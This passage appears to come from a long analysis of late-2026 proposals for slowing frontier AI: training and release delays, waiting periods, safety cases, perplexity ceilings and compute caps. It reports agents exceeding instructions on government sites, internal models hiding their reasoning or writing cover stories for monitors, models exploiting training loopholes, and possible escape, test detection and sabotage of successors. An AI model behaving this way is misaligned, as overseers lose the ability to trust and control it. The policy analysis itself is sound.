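Holding a model back might even speed up research, because the company can use chips for research that would otherwise be serving customers. A week after Astra came out, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This shows that chips were scarce enough for the choice between the two uses to matter, but not that OpenAI moved any to research before Astra's release.

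OpenAI soon did the reverse and stopped training while it continued to release models. On September 25, it paused training of its latest models after reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Four days later, it released another model that it had rated Critical for cybersecurity (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau*, 2026). A company can sell a finished model without training it further, but a reader who saw only that OpenAI had "paused" could easily have assumed that new products would stop as well.

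### Keeping the strongest models inside

By late November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further and never release the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that the companies had found them difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release such models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

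A company that kept its best model internal could still sell products for business, science and mathematics, and criminals would have much less opportunity to misuse the model. But its own staff would still rely on a model they could not fully control, and outsiders would know less about what AI can do. Models that deceive people are a concern even if they are used only internally. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them.

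In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's answer, as Mills reports it, covered only releases, but six days earlier the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external release.

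According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which are software that detects dangerous requests. This fits Anthropic's answer to Axios. Better classifiers reduce the danger from customers, so it makes sense to delay a release until they are ready, but they would help much less with a model that breaks out of one of Anthropic's own tests.

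### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. The company needed time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

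It makes sense to strengthen security before training rather than afterwards. Once a company has trained a model, the weights are files that a thief can copy and use without repeating the months of computing that produced them, and security added after the theft can't undo it.

The delay covered one training run. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and continued the rest of its research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Parekh writes that dozens of technical staff had already moved from Anthropic's RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capability leads. These moves could slow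 Anthropic's research more than the delay does, depending on how many people remain on the teams they left. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week late start would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the delay, but even so, it would be at most a tenth of the six weeks. He expects more from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before new models may help with capabilities research, if the company keeps it up.

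The delay shrinks because researchers keep finding better training methods with the help of the existing models while the new run waits. The run that starts in January can then use methods that didn't exist in November. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

A rough calculation, much simpler than Lifland's model, shows how a delay of weeks can set research back by only days. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than its existing models do. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back about two and a half days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set it back three weeks. So a six-week delay slows progress more when each new model speeds up research more, which is what companies expect as they approach full automation.

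The estimate may also be too low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress in training methods depends on training at ever larger scale, because some methods work only at large scale. If so, six weeks of small experiments cannot fully replace six weeks of a large run. He also notes that METR found no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic, which is some evidence against this possibility.

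Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring how much of its lead a company loses, whereas Lifland was measuring time gained before AI becomes dangerous, so they can both be right. A company with a three-month lead gives up almost half of it by waiting six weeks, but the public may gain only a few days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Even then, the delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic has much better security and alignment by the time it trains the model.

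### What six weeks is worth

A measurement METR published on November 20 helps put these delays in proportion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

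If that pace continues, the length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 after *m* months. Six weeks, or about 1.4 months, gives a factor of 1.3, which is 30% growth. A year gives a factor of ten. The table shows how much growth a halt to all progress would prevent, depending on how long it lasted.

| All progress stops for | Growth avoided | What a 27-hour limit would have become |
|---|---|---|
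| 2 to 3 days | 1% to 2% | About 27.5 hours |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| 1 year | Tenfold | 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |

Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks, but by Lifland's estimate it belongs in the top row because only one run stopped. A six-week halt to all AI R&D at every frontier company would belong in the second row.

The estimates of percentage growth are more reliable than the task lengths in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10% margin applies to METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by 27% to 34% in six weeks and eightfold to thirteenfold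 in a year.

However, benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a six-week halt would hold back less than 30% growth in useful work, but AI would also take longer to become capable of the most dangerous things.

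### How to spot a hollow delay

A release delay has no real effect if the company would not have released the model any earlier without it. The company may have needed another month to fix ordinary bugs or to find enough chips to serve customers. To rule this out, you would need a launch plan written before the company announced the delay and a dated list of the safety tests that the model failed and later passed. OpenAI published unusually specific information about Astra, including the length of its RL pause and the date it restarted the large run, but not the planned launch date, which you would need to calculate the length of the release delay.

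Even a genuine release delay may not slow progress. Checking would require company records showing how many staff and agents used the model internally during the delay, how much computing power they used, and how much of that went to building the next model. Public benchmarks don't measure this. METR's November figures are for public models, so if companies stopped releasing their best work, the published trend would flatten while progress continued inside the companies.

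A company that announces a training delay might not have been ready to start anyway. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that a deception on this scale would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. That is some reassurance against an outright lie, but everything Amodei wrote could be true even if Anthropic had planned to start in November and would have slipped to January anyway, for example because chips arrived late. The training schedule from before the decision and the chip delivery dates would show whether the run could have started in November.

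A company can also make up the lost time. A 12-week run that starts six weeks late can in principle still finish on the original date if the company uses twice as many chips. So it matters when the January run ends and whether it is the same size as the one planned for November.

The most useful single record would be a weekly account of how much computing power the company used for each purpose, from a few months before the delay to a few months after it. It should separate pretraining, RL, experiments, safety work, running models for customers, and running models for the company's own researchers. Embedded evaluators with access to such records could check the account without publishing trade secrets. If pretraining dropped to zero in November and December while experiments and RL on existing models grew by the same amount, the company would have rearranged its research and might not have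 slowed it at all. If the chips went to safety tests or sat idle instead, the company would have slowed its research.

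## Waiting before a new model helps to build the next one

A waiting period bars a company from using a new frontier model to improve future ones for a set time after training ends. It applies to every new frontier model, whereas a late training run delays only one. Companies often use new models to improve future ones without waiting, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

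Amodei's November essay describes a long wait that he wants written into law and a short one that Anthropic is trying on its own. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed that companies use a model for AI R&D only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. But Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to ask for a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

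### How the wait works

Suppose a company with a 14-day wait finishes training a model on March 1. The wait runs from that day until March 15. During it, staff may test the model, look for misalignment and try to get around its safeguards, but they may not ask it to write code for the next training run, suggest experiments or design training tasks. The previous model keeps doing that work until the wait ends, when the new model can take over.

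The legal version would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, the developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Anthropic's version lasts 14 days and applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Amodei says the company may add days over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

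Amodei wants the rule to draw a line somewhere between routine help from AI and "full" recursive self-improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

In an AI company, the chain reaction is each model helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would limit it to 26 generations a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Developers don't yet produce new generations every two weeks, so Anthropic's limit would matter most later, if AI became able to build a successor in days. Lifland and colleagues see a political advantage in this. People who doubt that AI progress will speed up dramatically have little reason to oppose a wait, because if they are right, it will hardly affect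 companies.

The wait also gives staff a chance to find a model's faults before it can pass them on. A model that has learned to cheat may leave the same loopholes in its successor's training tasks if it starts writing them on the first day. A two-week wait gives testers time to notice the cheating first. Lifland and colleagues worry about the more serious risk that a model will deliberately sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. A long enough wait would delay the opportunity for a model capable of this.

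During the wait, the company can still start its next training run, sell the new model, and have its researchers look for better methods with the help of older models. The wording of Anthropic's promise doesn't stop customers from using the new model for AI research during the 14 days, so if Anthropic released a model immediately, a rival could use it to work on its own next model before Anthropic did.

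### Which models have to wait

"Advances the frontier" could refer to Anthropic's own frontier or the industry's. If OpenAI already has a stronger model, Anthropic's best model so far doesn't advance the industry's frontier, so on a literal reading Anthropic would not have to wait before using it to build the next one. But the model would still be better at AI research than the ones Anthropic's staff used before. If the wait is meant to slow the loop inside a company, the company should compare each new model with its own previous ones.

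The legal version has a similar problem with the word "significantly". Instead of releasing one model that makes its research 25% faster, a company could release five updates, each making research about 4.6% faster than the one before, for the same total speedup. If no single update counts as significant, the company never has to wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a way to close this gap. It compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a series of small gains adds up until the rule applies. A whole family of models is covered as soon as any version of it is substantially more capable than that earlier model. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would pay a penalty, and weak models would be exempt altogether.

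### When training is over

Training has no obvious last day. Pretraining may finish weeks before post-training does, and developers often keep adjusting a model after staff have begun to use it. If a 14-day wait starts at the end of pretraining, it could end while post-training is still going on, and the company would lose no time. If it starts only after the final adjustment, staff might use an unfinished model before the wait begins. Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days "after training", which does not clearly rule this out.

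annawang's answer is to attach the wait to checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight would produce a different code. Staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the filing, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor would know when the clock started and could check that the model in use was the one that had waited.

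The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered forbidding that as well, but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers would also keep finding better training methods while they waited, and could catch up quickly afterwards. The proposal allows one exception to the wait. If a harmful model were already causing damage, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to respond.

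A developer that filed a checkpoint every few days would nearly always have one that had just finished its wait, so its researchers would be working with a model a fixed number of days behind the company's best. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) calls this a deployment lag and distinguishes it from a freeze, which bars any model above a set capability level from doing AI R&D, however long ago the company trained it.

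METR's trend gives a rough idea of how far behind such a model would be. If the best model can complete 27-hour tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, a model 14 days older can complete tasks of about 25 hours, one 60 to 90 days older 15 to 18 hours, and one nine months older about five hours. These figures assume that models improve smoothly, although they often improve in jumps. Still, they show how little Anthropic's researchers would give up by using a model two weeks older than the best one.

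### What counts as helping

The two versions also describe the forbidden work differently. Anthropic promises not to use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so whether work is forbidden depends on what the researchers intend. The legal version forbids using the model to enhance future frontier models, so the answer depends more on the result. Anthropic's wording is broader in one respect, because it covers research on all future models, not only frontier ones.

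Intentions are hard to check because the same work can improve both safety and capability. Amodei lists writing code to filter data among the mundane tasks models already do, and partly blames faulty training tasks for Anthropic's recent incidents. A better filter for those tasks would make the next model safer, and probably more capable too, because the model would spend less of its training learning to exploit loopholes. An engineer who asked the new model to write that filter on day three of the wait could honestly call it safety work.

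Parekh reports that safety and security teams may use the new model during the 14 days. This exemption is reasonable because a stronger model might find security flaws that would otherwise go unfixed for those two weeks. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its own models found many of them. But if the purpose of the wait is to learn whether the model can be trusted, it is risky to try it first on security systems. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting the model report flaws while people or older models make the changes.

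Lifland and colleagues would also like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but they would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. One of their ideas would make abuse less attractive by having each company do its safety research on a separate share of its computers and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used those computers to make its models more capable would be paying for research that its competitors could read.

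Someone would still have to decide whether the model's work amounted to AI R&D. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to make this judgment with some trial and error. The auditors would need a rule about finished work as well as work in progress. If a safety team has the new model build a set of training tasks on day five, and the pretraining team copies them on day ten, the model has helped its successor during the wait even though nobody asked it to.

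Test results raise the same difficulty. Suppose tests show that the new model is much better at long programming tasks, and staff trace the improvement to a change in its training. They can immediately apply that change to the next model, with the old model's help. A rule that prevented this would have to stop staff from learning anything from the tests, which would defeat much of the purpose of waiting.

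### How much time the wait gains

Neither version stops the previous model from helping, and this largely determines how much a wait slows progress. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the old model makes research go *r*₁ times as fast as it would without AI, and the new model makes it go *r*₂ times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, the company gets through *W* × *r*₁ days' worth of unaided research. With the new model it would have needed only *W* × *r*₁/*r*₂ days to do the same work. The difference is the time lost:

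delay = *W*(1 − *r*₁/*r*₂)

Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as unaided work, which is close to METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and the new model makes it 2.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the company uses the old model to do 28 days' worth of unaided research. The same work would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so the wait delays the research by 2.8 days. If six generations in a row each bring the same 25% improvement, the waits delay the last of them by about 17 days in total.

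The table gives the total delay over six generations for other improvements and waits, assuming that each wait ends before the next model is ready.

| Effect of each new model on research | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |
| Twice as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Five times as fast | 67 days | 288 days | 432 days |
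| All research stops during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

Häggström's calculation gives the 84 days in the bottom row. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. He multiplied six by 14 days and concluded that the promise would give humanity less than three extra months. To be generous to Amodei, he assumed that all progress stops during each wait and that no better methods accumulate for use afterwards. He added that six generations may be far too many. If the old model keeps working and each new one is 25% better, the delay shrinks to two and a half weeks.

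The company may lose less than the formula suggests. If Anthropic already spent five days testing each model before researchers could use it, a 14-day wait would add only nine days. It could also compensate by running more copies of the old model during the wait. But if each new model arrived before the wait for the previous one ended, researchers would fall two or more generations behind and lose more time.

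The AI Futures Project has made more detailed estimates with its computer model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland reports them for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers, so that it can fully automate AI R&D, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
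|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he called generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumed that the rule stays in place throughout "takeoff", the period of rapid acceleration he expects as AI takes over AI research. Anthropic has promised less than that, since it is running an experiment and may exempt small updates. Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide ranges and highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's figures do not independently support his, because both rely on the same model and any mistake in it would affect both.

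The estimates are still plausible under the simple formula. If improvements come in many small steps and every step has to wait, the total delay is roughly *W* × ln *R*, where *W* is the length of each wait, ln is the natural logarithm, and *R* is how many times as fast research is by the end. The total delay equals one wait, as in Lifland's two weeks for full automation, if research becomes about 2.7 times as fast, and two waits if it becomes about 7.4 times as fast. Someone who expects a smaller speedup from AI should expect a shorter delay.

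Gould and Bostock say the results are modest because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hopes for. The 126 days they estimate for a 60-day wait is about a third of a year. At the same ratio of delay to wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the ratio falls as waits grow, from 2.6 for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. This makes the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August look less extreme.

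By comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of a company's computing power spent on capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would gain about a year. Lifland and his co-author rate such caps as similar to deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when each new model helps more in building the next. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose post prompted their comparison, prefers to block internal deployment.

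### Whether 14 days is worth having

Amodei recommends a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors, who had bought shares in Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut earlier that month. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

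That is true, but two weeks may be too short to learn what is wrong with a model. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as ones that appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model remembers earlier sessions. Testers who wanted to run an exercise as long as the Hugging Face attack, study the records, correct the model and repeat the exercise could easily use up the whole wait.

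The 14-day wait also ends whether the test results are reassuring, alarming or unfinished, and a company that did no testing could still say it had waited. annawang mentions the alternative of a wait that ends only when the developer meets some condition. The 14-day promise does not require Anthropic to hold a model back for longer if it finds a problem, though it can choose to. According to The Straits Times, it has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

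Lifland wants a wait longer than 90 days, but he calls the 14-day version "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice. He and his colleagues disagreed in August about whether to slow AI aggressively right away, but they all wanted to try moderate measures so that companies and governments would know how to use stronger ones.

A trial would force Anthropic to settle questions that are easy to leave open in an essay. The company would have to decide which checkpoint starts the waiting period, cut off most researchers' access to the new model, and rule on requests for exceptions. If it gets a definition wrong during a 14-day trial, it may lose a few days of research or allow one model to be used too early. The same mistake in a 90-day law could keep every frontier company from using its best model to fix security holes, or leave a loophole that lasts until the law changes.

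Others can learn from the trial only if Anthropic reports what happened. For each model, it could publish when training ended, when the wait began and ended, how long staff would have waited anyway, and what exceptions it allowed. It could also describe the cases its staff argued about, such as the data filter that is both safety work and capability research. Amodei says he hopes to formalize the voluntary steps over time, and those cases would show lawmakers which definitions need the most work.

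## Deciding when a developer must hold back

A waiting period ends on schedule, even if the tests have gone badly. Four other proposals from November 2026 instead tie progress to a measurement or a safety condition. Someone has to choose what to measure, set the threshold and decide when work may continue, and companies will have reasons to look for ways around each rule.

### Thresholds with safety conditions

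Amodei's November essay lists five principles for legislation. The fifth is titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to Mowshowitz. As quoted by Lifland, it means blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under the other principles, companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

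OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to itself when it held Astra back until it judged the safeguards good enough. But OpenAI also defined "Critical", ran the tests and assessed its own safeguards. Amodei's version would let the government dispute the company's conclusions.

A company can present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that a given model is safe enough for a given use. The idea comes from older industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

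Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a coding agent and must show that the model won't break out of the company's systems. The company could argue that the model lacks the skill, and point to tests in which it tried and failed. If the model has the skill, the company could argue that monitors would catch an attempt in time, and describe exercises in which staff told a model to slip past them. Or it could argue that the model wouldn't try, based on how it behaves when it seems to believe nobody is watching. Lack of skill is the easiest to demonstrate, but that argument stops working as models improve.

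Showing that a capable model wouldn't try to escape takes many tests. If a model makes no attempt in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day might then see up to 3,000 attempts a day. To show that the rate is below one attempt a day, it would need about three million tests without an attempt. This assumes the model behaves the same way at work as in tests, which may not be true if it can detect that it is being tested.

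The AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are the wrong basis for pacing at the moment. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

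Westover would object even if a perfect test could show whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company can create danger without deploying anything, for example by discovering better training methods that are then stolen. It may also find that it cannot stop as fast as it expected. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that makes a real sacrifice now gives them better evidence and leaves more time to negotiate with other countries.

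Amodei's principle avoids some of this criticism because Westover is attacking a rule that blocks only deployment, whereas Amodei would also block training and require better security. But the principle would not stop research, so a company that has stopped at a threshold could keep finding better methods, and thieves could still steal them.

A rule that halts a company after a bad test result also gives it a reason to avoid tests that might produce one. Westover worries that companies would run fewer hacking exercises and release fewer models, so the public would know less about what AI can do. The mandatory testing that Amodei wants would help, but only if the testers try hard to get the model's best performance. A model often does much better with good instructions, suitable tools and several attempts, so a company that wants a low score can withhold them.

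Westover fears both that safety cases would stop too little and that they might hold companies back long enough for an adversary to get ahead. Either could happen because there is no agreed standard for a good enough case. Auditors could reject every model or pass them all, depending on how strict they are, and regulators could favor one company over another. Lifland expects constant disputes over these decisions but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own activities in the public interest.

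I would not dismiss the condition altogether, since it rewards useful work.

A 60-day wait delays careful and careless companies equally, while a safety condition lets a company move sooner if it gets better at alignment and security.

### A shared capability ceiling

On November 22, eight days before Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked rival labs to agree on limits that none of them would cross. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes building a modern AI model as mostly training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from getting better at this. He therefore proposes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts, could serve as a shared yardstick for general intelligence, however much of the research AI does itself.

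A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

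OpenAI publishes log-perplexities, meaning the average before the last step (1.39 in this example). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to about 2.2, and Pachocki's range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, where the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

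Stanciuc reports that these seemingly small drops brought fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what the next window will bring either, and that labs may not be testing for it.

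Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of particular skills because developers can estimate a large run's final score from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A lab could therefore tell before starting a run whether it was likely to cross the limit, whereas it can test a model's hacking skills only once the model exists.

To compare scores, labs would have to use the same text. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its models on code it had kept out of their training data. Code is often more predictable than prose, so a rival that used newspaper articles could get a worse score with an equally good model. If the test text had leaked into a model's training data, the model could partly recite it and would look better than it is.

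Labs would also need a common unit, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 120. One model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 180. The first scores 1.0 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed through Pachocki's window. Both models score 0.2 per character.

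This matters for the two leading companies because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Davidmanheim warns that an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that the difference is easy to adjust for and that they weren't making a specific proposal. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that its graph may not correct for this.

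Perplexity also misses most of what a model learns after pretraining, which is harder to fix. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A ceiling set in 2023 at slightly better than GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed GPT-5.2, which is a far better agent. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and those other measurements would have to capture what perplexity misses.

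A lab could also cheat by deliberately making its model's perplexity worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this is easy to do while barely harming the abilities that matter. For example, a lab could train the model to do badly on the kind of code in the test. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures but agrees that sabotage would be simple. An auditor could make sabotage harder by choosing the test text after training and keeping it secret.

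Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would stay below the ceiling until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects today's main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further over the same period, and models to get better at recognizing tests. So labs would have to replace the failing methods before they built models above the ceiling. Pachocki's milestone is more specific than Amodei's "adequate time", but Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a ceiling with a strict condition could last for years.

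Pachocki wants an industry standard to specify both the level of the first limit and what labs must achieve before going beyond it. Stanciuc reports that Pachocki did not say where that limit should be set or when it should take effect. He expects important new abilities in the window from 0.70 to 0.68, but he did not propose that window as the limit.

Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped the field could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed the figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Publishing them put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see how far it has got. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own figures and complained that the company prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific measure.

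### A limit relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people stay in control.

In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This second principle is close to Amodei's, so by the end of November the heads of both companies supported some version of a threshold with a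 safety condition.

Perplexity, which the essay refers to as a measure of progress, is a poor way to compare AI with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token. AI therefore passed people on this measure long before it could do most office jobs.

METR's task lengths come closer, because they are based on how long a skilled person needs to do a task. Suppose governments barred models that could complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 170 hours, with a 50% success rate. On METR's current trend, public models would reach that limit in nine or ten months. This limit is only an illustration, and OpenAI has not proposed such a level.

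A limit on how smart one model may be would also ignore how many copies a company runs. Thousands of copies of a model no smarter than a good engineer could together do far more work than the company's staff could check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they worked together.

"Evolving" is the vaguest word in the proposal. It could mean that the limit becomes stricter as evidence of danger builds up, that it rises whenever companies are ready to pass it, or that it rises because people who use AI become more capable. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if developers must prove that their safeguards work at each threshold. But until somebody sets the thresholds and decides who judges the proof, OpenAI can support the proposal without changing its plans.

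### A cap on computing power for AI R&D

An AI R&D compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. Applying the cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe or how capable it is. Larsen and Dean, who assumed a 15% cap when they estimated a year's delay, describe how a company could count the computing power it uses this way.

The company first logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code, data or model it used. Chips differ in speed, so the company converts their hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not improve capabilities. An independent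 auditor checks the report.

Larsen and Dean give an example of what the totals might look like before and after a company slows down. Their example moves most of the computing power from research to customers:

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
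| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

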